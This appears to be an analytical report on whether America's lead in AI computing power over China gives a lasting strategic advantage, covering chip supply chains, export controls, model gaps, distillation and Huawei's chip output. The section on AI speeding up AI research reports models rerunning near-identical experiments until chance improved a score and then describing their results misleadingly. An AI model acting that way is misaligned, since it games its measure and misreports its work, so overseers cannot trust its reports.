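# Does a lead in AI computing power give lasting strategic advantage?

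## What a compute lead is and what it is supposed to buy

Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. American companies own most of it, and firms in the United States and allied countries dominate nearly every step of making the chips. China, the only other country with an AI industry on a comparable scale, has far less compute. Since 2022 the United States has restricted what China can buy, on the theory that more compute means better AI, and that better AI means a stronger economy, a stronger military and more influence abroad. People who debate this theory mostly agree that the gap is large, but disagree about how much advantage it gives the United States.

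### Chips, memory and how to count them

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, and training or running a model consists almost entirely of such calculations. Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, while Google has its own line, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia's 2022 flagship, the H100, cost $34,000 at release. At full load, one H100 uses about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven. A frontier project, meaning one that aims to match or come near the highest capability anyone has reached, needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips.

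Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processor in the same package. HBM feeds data to the cores that do the arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, and a chip with too little of it is idle much of the time. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. In late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on how many chips the industry could build, and Chinese manufacturers have great difficulty making it.

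Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, over weeks of computation. Inference is running the finished model for users. Both need AI chips, so a company has to divide its chips between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. At least in 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company with more chips can therefore try more ideas and serve more customers, as well as build a bigger model.

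Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power because some chips are many times as powerful as others. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Epoch AI's data, says China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their processing power, because it relies on weaker chips. Analysts therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same rated speed. Epoch AI bases this conversion on each chip's highest rate of 8-bit operations, which are calculations on numbers eight binary digits long, or on its 16-bit rate if the chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic.

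A chip's rated speed is only a rough guide to how much useful work it does, especially in inference, where fetching the model's parameters from memory often causes the delay. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to the listing in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. China's worst shortage is in memory, so measuring its compute in H100-equivalents may well overstate its position.

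The world had roughly 17 to 20 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million, a number that had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch puts Google's share at 5 million, about a quarter of the total, which implies closer to 20 million worldwide.

### Who makes the chips

Chip production starts with a design. The leading designers are the American companies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and the main Chinese designer is Huawei. A cutting-edge design takes a year or longer and produces a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains.

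The American designers send those files to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in Arizona and also in Japan and Germany. Huawei has to use a separate manufacturing chain because American rules restrict its access to TSMC, and Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

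SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the HBM. They ship it to TSMC, which packages it with the processor.

Chipmakers depend on the companies that make their tools. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a paper from the conservative American think tank American Compass, names Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea as the allies whose firms are strongest in chipmaking machinery and plants.

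So the American lead depends partly on other countries. American firms dominate design and data centres, but a chip that Nvidia designs in California can't be made without a Dutch machine, Korean memory and a Taiwanese factory. A firm's nationality also gives its government less control than one might suppose. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded where firms have their headquarters and where they produce. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. In their view, neither headquarters nor production in a country is enough to establish that its government has control.

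### Who holds the world's compute

Suppose an American cloud company puts Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a developer in Beijing. That compute is American if counted by owner, Malaysian if counted by location, and Chinese if counted by user. Much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from which of these methods is used.

Epoch AI has counted AI chips by owner, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and by destination, using customs records, in work listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), by former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, gives the share of compute that each country's firms control. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) give only a ratio. The Rhodium study compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute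 available to Chinese firms.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Ownership, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 14 to 1 |
| Parrack | National totals, October 2026 | – | – | about 9 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Where chips ended up since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 to 1 |
| Kahl | Control by firms, January 2026 | roughly 70% | around 10% | about 7 to 1 |
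| Rhodium Group | Installed in the US against available to Chinese firms | – | – | about 6 to 1 |

The five companies in the top row are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The Chinese figure beside them is low partly because Epoch leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch estimates elsewhere that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all the compute in the country. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies own 5%, or 1 million, adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises China's share to about 8%, and adding the highest estimate raises it to 13%. Even then, the five American companies would own more than five times as much.

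Compute that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres appears in neither the ownership figure nor the smuggling figure, because Epoch AI counts chips as smuggled only if they physically enter China. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's AI compute by more than 60%. Rhodium's ratio is the lowest in the table and also uses the broadest count of Chinese compute.

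Users and owners of computing power differ inside the United States too. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch's median estimate is that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, more than all Chinese companies together owned. But no single lab has all of the country's computing power. Parrack starts from a national ratio of nine to one and puts a leading American lab's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one.

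American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* gives a much higher figure, attributing 96% of the world's compute capacity to American firms (Nvidia 67%, Google 18% and Amazon 11%). It counts chips by designer, so an Nvidia chip in a Shanghai data centre adds to the American total. The figure therefore measures the strength of American chip design, not who has use of the chips.

These figures are all estimates, and they are not fully independent because some of them share data. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), for example, used Epoch's data to compare computing clusters. They treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so little about China's computing infrastructure is public. The direction of change is less doubtful. The five American companies owned 63% of the world's compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, while the Chinese share fell. In the first half of 2026, 78% of new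 compute went to the United States.

### The export controls

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before they sell listed goods, software or services to certain buyers. The first American controls in this area against China covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies, and in October 2022 Washington extended them to advanced AI chips in general. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the purpose is to limit China's access to the computing power that advanced AI requires, and that semiconductors were never the main point. The United States and several allies also restrict sales of the most advanced lithography machines and of components such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Washington tightened the chip rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold for the Chinese market, and then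 loosened them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip at the time. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved against remote access, in which customers rent American chips in overseas data centres.

### A lead, a durable advantage and a decisive one

"America is ahead in AI" can mean at least three things, and people often use evidence for the weakest claim to argue for the strongest. The weakest is that the United States has a temporary lead, meaning that it now has more compute or better models than China. The estimates above leave no doubt that it has more compute. Dan Wang puts the American labs six to nine months ahead on models in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026), an essay for the Hoover Institution.

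A durable advantage is a lead that lasts for years and changes what the leader can obtain from others, such as better terms of trade, political concessions or restraint in a crisis. A large stock of chips does not secure this by itself, because chips age fast. Epoch found that the median time between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. The growth of the world's total stock matters even more. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the stock will grow at about the same rate. A country that held 70% of it and then bought nothing for a year would end up with 28%. The ability to keep getting most of each year's new chips could last, but it depends on the supply chain and on money.

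A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals combined. No ratio of chips is enough to establish one, because the lead must also reinforce itself faster than rivals can respond. The usual candidate for such a process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Rhodium describes this as a spectrum. Labs already use AI to write code and tune chips, while models that build their successors without human involvement are not yet possible but may be near. Rhodium's fundamental question is whether that last stage would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have effects that spread out over time. Being six months ahead could matter more than everything that follows in the first case, but would be only a six-month head start in the second.

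American policy has tended to blur these claims. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the AI Race". In Kahl's reading, it promised overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical gains to whichever country came to dominate the technology, as though there were one finish line. Kahl thinks each country could end up ahead in a different part of AI. That could happen even if the United States kept a lasting lead in compute, and it would still disappoint the administration.

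### From chips to power

The reasoning behind the policy is that more and better chips let a country's companies build better models and run more copies of them. Businesses would use those models to produce more at home, and would sell chips, data centres and AI services abroad, where customers may come to depend on them. Governments would then use the wealth, the dependence and the models to gain military strength and political influence.

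Only part of a compute lead carries through to models and research. In Wang's figures, about seven times the compute goes with a lead in models of six to nine months. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab's 3.5-fold compute edge might make its research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival's at equal capability, because adding experiments and AI researchers brings diminishing returns. That is still a large advantage in research speed, but it is not the same thing as the nine-to-one ratio with which the argument began.

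Supporters think the compute lead gives an advantage at every later stage, first by speeding up research and then by allowing more AI workers to run in the economy and the armed forces. Parrack argues that this holds even if China's models are as good as America's, since the United States could run about nine times as many of them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) made a similar case. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year but argued that America's real advantage was its total compute.

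Critics think the lead erodes because each later stage also needs things that chips cannot supply, and because China can reach the same ends by other routes. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers, short of compute and steered by Beijing, as competing along other lines of progress. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) points to China's protected home market and vast production capacity, a combination that it argues only a coalition of Western countries could match. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that Chinese investment could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control, and that America's traditional partners, uneasy about relying on American technology, might look for alternatives. Bresnick's *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) observes that the chips and cloud services in which the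 United States leads also give Chinese models a way to spread.

Some of the most vocal advocates on each side have money at stake. Anthropic, which Rhodium places among the advocates of tight controls, competes with Chinese developers to sell models. Jensen Huang, the longtime head of Nvidia, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute, for which Nvidia would sell the chips.

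## How more computing power becomes better models, and how long the lead lasts

A developer with more chips can train a larger model on more data. The results improve so predictably that researchers describe the improvement with formulas called scaling laws. The compute used for the largest language-model training runs grew four- to fivefold a year until at least early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some training compute now goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly, using compute on failed attempts as well as successful ones, and training strengthens whatever worked.

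Experiments use most of a lab's research compute, partly because a technique that improves a small model may not improve a large one, and researchers find out mainly by training larger models with it. Some inventions are also most useful to the labs with the most compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves more compute as training runs grow. It also credits Google and OpenAI, which both have many chips, with Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

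More chips can often improve a finished model's results too, by letting it work longer on a problem or letting many copies run at once. Running models for customers also earns the money to buy more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company then signed contracts for several gigawatts of new computing capacity.

### From a compute ratio to a lead in time

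To turn a ratio of chips into a lead in time, ask how long ago the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute and its own stock multiplies by g every year. The stock was smaller by a factor of g^t a lead of t years ago, so g^t must equal R, which gives

t = ln R / ln g

If the ratio is tenfold and computing power grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, the AI Index figure for the world's total, then t = ln(10) / ln(3.3) = 2.30 / 1.19, or about 1.9 years.

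Because the lead depends on the logarithm of the ratio R, large changes in the ratio change the lead only modestly. Each doubling of R adds seven months, whether the ratio goes from 5 to 10 or from 10 to 20. The lead is also shorter when compute grows faster. A tenfold ratio would give a lead of 1.7 years if compute grew fourfold a year, which is roughly OpenAI's recent pace, and 3.3 years if growth slowed to twofold.

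This 1.9-year lead is in chips. The lead in models is the same only if compute grows at the same steady rate on both sides, each country puts the same share of its compute into its best model, and the follower gets from its chips today what the leader got from the same number of chips 1.9 years ago. The last condition is false, because researchers find methods to get more out of each chip every year, and many of those methods spread.

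Suppose that better methods multiply the value of a chip by a factor of a each year, and that both sides learn of them at the same time. The lead is then t = ln R / ln(g × a). If a = 3, a value chosen only for illustration, a tenfold compute ratio gives a lead of 1.0 years instead of 1.9.

### How far behind Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common scale built from many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points, and the overall leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days before.

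Cybersecurity tests give a longer gap between open-weight models and the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index of hacking ability, on which the top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own evaluations for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that the gap had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, separated public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

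| Source | What it compares with the closed or American frontier | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
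| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | All Chinese models, general ability | since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, public and private tests | 2026 | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private |

With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, a compute ratio of only 1.35 would give a three-month lead under the simple formula, and a ratio of 2 would give a seven-month lead. Estimates of the actual national ratio range from about 6 to 14.

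Part of the discrepancy may arise because the measurements cover only public models. As Raschka notes, the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated software exploits by itself, only to selected partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, found that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities five months after that announcement. Chinese labs may hold back models too, so the gap between the best systems inside each country's labs could be larger or smaller than the public one, though only American labs are known to have kept a leading model from general release.

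Public scores also overstate the ability of models that developers have tuned to the tests, which would explain why the gap on private benchmarks is about twice as long. The measured gap also depends on release dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, only because a month had passed. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that its predecessor, Kimi K3, had cut the gap from more than a year to about four months in July. Chinese labs then released little of note for two months, according to the commentary, while American labs released a series of flagship models.

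All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap is longer if the leader is speeding up and the follower is not, but no benchmark can measure it yet.

### Why the lead in models is shorter than the lead in chips

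American companies spread their compute across many models and other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI compute, but its own best open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in Raschka's comparison, almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

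This explains less than it seems to, because Chinese companies divide their chips too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the United States had five times as much compute as China, and that OpenAI had five to ten times as much as DeepSeek. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, while the simple formula gives a lag of nearly two years for a tenfold gap in compute. Even Parrack's lower estimate, a ratio of 3.5 to one between leading labs, gives a lag of 13 months.

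The concentration of compute in single projects could matter more in future. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20%. The American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, which by the formula gives it a lead of four to seven months, close to the group's forecast of three to six. But American compute is becoming more concentrated too. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their combined share will double in two and a half years.

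Methods spread quickly because researchers publish papers and change employers, and competitors can learn a good deal by using a finished model. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. This spread shortens the leader's lead in time, because a follower can apply newer methods to the amount of compute the leader used earlier. It doesn't change the ratio between them. Epoch AI points out that ideas flow in both directions, so a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold. Even a lab that understood an invention on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

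A developer can transfer some of a strong model's ability directly to its own model by training it on the strong model's answers to a large number of questions, a method called distillation. Epoch AI compared several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One with about a fifth as many active parameters as R1 scored 92.8% on a set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97.3%, and 49.1% on difficult science questions, against 71.5%. Distillation can therefore transfer a narrow skill using very little computing power, but broad knowledge declines as the distilled model gets smaller.

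Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. A lab that distils still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, and American companies can deny the lab access to their best models.

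American companies and agencies tried to cut distillation off in late summer 2026. The quiet months that followed in China looked to many observers like proof that Chinese labs had depended on it. 佘 takes the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October as a counterexample, and reports that Moonshot credits the leap in K3 to its own inventions, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) and a new form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another). Moonshot has an interest in saying so, and Anthropic has an interest in accusing it of distillation. One release within a few months of the crackdown can't settle the matter, since Moonshot could have gathered training data before the crackdown began.

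Chinese labs also train on American chips rented abroad or smuggled in. This is one reason some estimates of the national ratio are as low as 6 to 1. In the simple formula, that ratio gives a lead eight or nine months shorter than 14 to 1 does.

Rough arithmetic suggests that these causes are large enough to account for the gap. If both sides share methods that improve threefold a year, Parrack's 13-month lead drops to between six and seven months. If distillation then halves the effective compute ratio, the lead drops to about three months. The threefold improvement and the halving are both assumptions, so the agreement with the benchmarks does not show how much each cause contributes.

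### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) attributes the short gap between American and Chinese models to Chinese labs' access to American chips and models, which Washington could cut off. It argues that these labs have talent, data and cheap energy, but too little compute and too little money to pay for more. They keep up by smuggling and renting chips, distilling American models, and using those models in their own research. Better methods can't make up for the shortage, according to the paper, because developing them requires experiments that also need chips. It expects this effect to strengthen as AI does more of the research, so that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead.

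Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the leaks. Its paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the leaks are closed, an American model released that year has no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030, and the United States can use its position to bargain with Beijing over AI rules and trade. In the other, the leaks stay open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains the advantage by putting slightly weaker AI to use faster and selling it more cheaply abroad.

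Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. For that ratio, the simple formula gives a lead of 24 months, and the version with shared methods gives just over 12. These figures roughly match Anthropic's range, but they assume that the whole national ratio carries over to the leading labs, and the upper figure also assumes that Chinese labs learn nothing from American research. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Even if smuggling and fraudulent accounts were stopped, labs could still read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. The largest gap that Epoch has recorded since 2023 is 14 months, so only the lower end of Anthropic's range has a precedent.

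Anthropic, which sells expensive closed models, is asking the government to restrict rivals that sell cheap ones. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer says that cheaper models can do many routine tasks at up to 50 times lower cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to the same article. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled the top American models on some general benchmarks. Later cyber measurements put China's lag at the low end of Amodei's range, so K3's results did not refute him. Epoch AI, which sells no models, also concludes that compute matters most for who can compete at the frontier.

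Some of the best support for Anthropic's view of the shortage comes from Chinese executives. Tang Jie, whom Epoch identifies as Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Anthropic's paper reports that executives at other leading Chinese labs say compute is a chief constraint and blame the export controls. It quotes one, at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips to China "huge, really huge". Anthropic selected these statements, and an executive who wants to buy foreign chips has a reason to stress how badly the company needs them.

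A shortage of chips limited how many people Moonshot could serve more visibly than it limited the quality of its model. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Yet three months later it launched a model about two months behind the frontier.

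### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's argument depends heavily on AI helping to build better AI, and evidence from late 2026 suggests that it already does. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, examined Anthropic's research from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check how firmly that evidence supports the estimate, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

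Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, take METR's numbers to mean that AI assistance alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Against a rival with no such help, a year at that pace would add about eight months of ordinary progress to the lead. But Chinese labs can use their own models, which are only months behind, and Anthropic complains that they use American ones as well. The American advantage is the difference between the two sides' speedups, which nobody has measured. It probably depends on how good the models are and how many copies each side can run.

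An experiment by Epoch AI gives more reason for scepticism. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way to refine a trained model. Human researchers had recently published such a method, which neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain once Epoch had corrected for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score and then described the results misleadingly, so a person would have to check everything they did. Newer models that already seemed to know the human method came closer to its gain but still fell short.

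This is compatible with METR's finding, because an assistant can save researchers a great deal of time without being able to replace them. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that the same GPT-5.6 Sol refined a smaller model on its own from a loosely written request. That kind of work needs much less invention. The experiment also covered only one problem, and the main models it tested were no longer the newest when the results appeared. In November, the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

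Lifland and colleagues expect the remaining gap to close soon, forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group member who expected this soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, so the forecast adds little independent support to METR's estimate. The group's methods also give different central dates, ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

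If they are right, compute will matter more. In earlier modelling, the AI Futures Project imagined that AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand, each as good as the best human. Progress sped up only 25 times, because the researchers still had to wait for chips to test their ideas. In that model, talent is no longer scarce and progress is limited by the computing power available for experiments, which favours the country with the most chips.

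A lead of this kind would still be vulnerable to theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained such a system in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the finished model. China would need chips to train a model from the stolen recipe. If it stole the finished model, it would need chips only to run it, but it could run far fewer copies than the United States.

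## How many AI chips China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which designs the Ascend series of AI chips, accounts for about 80% of the compute from Chinese-designed chips, so analysts use its output as a rough guide to the country's. To make an Ascend useful, Huawei needs processor dies, fast memory, a way to package the two together, a network to connect thousands of chips, and software. Chinese firms can supply some of each, but in 2026 their worst shortage is in memory.

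### Processor dies

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker and Huawei's main manufacturer, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC uses. It prints its finest layers with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, exposing each layer several times, which slows production and raises costs. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its roughly two-to-one lead through 2030.

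Large dies are especially hard to make. If defects land at random, the share of dies without one is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. The same defect rate would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working.

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. The Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, has two of about 400 mm² each. At the defect rate in the example, that change would raise the share of working dies from 18% to 35%. The real defect rate may differ, but Huawei probably chose smaller dies to raise that share.

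Smaller dies also have less processing power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire pointed out that the 950 would have less processing power than the 910C. McGuire, who argues for keeping the export controls, thought SMIC might be struggling and that TSMC might have made most or even all of the earlier Ascend dies.

Huawei got dies from TSMC by ordering them through a shell company, in breach of American rules. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 2.9 million of these dies and expected the stock to run out by the middle of 2026 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*).

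The same study was more optimistic about SMIC than most. It estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. Ascend dies used only a small part of that capacity. If SMIC made nothing else, it could produce tens of millions of them a year. Huawei is also building its own factories, and it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024. Patel and colleagues concluded that by the end of 2025 the supply of dies would no longer limit Ascend production.

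### High-bandwidth memory

China's largest memory company, CXMT, already makes ordinary memory in large volumes, but it came late to stacking memory dies into HBM.

Until 2026, Huawei relied mostly on foreign HBM. Washington announced export controls on it on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by the end of that month. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China in total, 7 million of them between the announcement and the deadline. Including shipments from other suppliers, China gathered 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them up in 2026.

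Epoch uses SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so capacity that CXMT adds late in one year contributes little to chip output until the next.

The quality of the memory is improving too. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun to make small quantities of HBM3E, which Nvidia's H200 uses. But Hess's *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (2026) reports that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's output works. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) puts SK Hynix's yield at roughly 70%, so CXMT needs about three times as many wafers to make the same amount of memory.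 CXMT sent its first samples to Alibaba's chip unit and to Cambricon, both of which compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM.

Huawei has found one way around the shortage. It sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950DT has HBM, while the 950PR probably uses slower memory, similar to that in phones, which CXMT can make in quantity. Huawei aims the 950PR at prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request. Prefill takes a lot of calculation for each byte the chip fetches from memory, so slow memory delays it less than it delays writing the answer.

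The version on sale falls a little short of Huawei's plan. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report that the 950PR card has 112 gigabytes (GB) of memory and a bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes a second (TB/s). Huawei had planned 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s.

How much HBM China makes is still uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that 240,000 Ascend 950DTs will use Chinese memory in 2026, which would take nearly a million stacks at four per chip. But in late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Either Epoch's estimate is too high, or Huawei has a supplier that outsiders have not identified.

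### Packaging

Packaging puts the dies and the memory side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with thousands of tiny wires. If one part or connection fails, the manufacturer may lose the whole package, including its scarce memory.

Huawei depends heavily on this step. In its 2025 roadmap, it promised to double the speed of the Ascend with each of the next two generations. SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. China is fairly well placed for this, because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades and many of the tools fall outside American export controls. But TSMC also plans to increase the size of the largest package it can build about two and a half times between 2026 and 2028.

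### Networking

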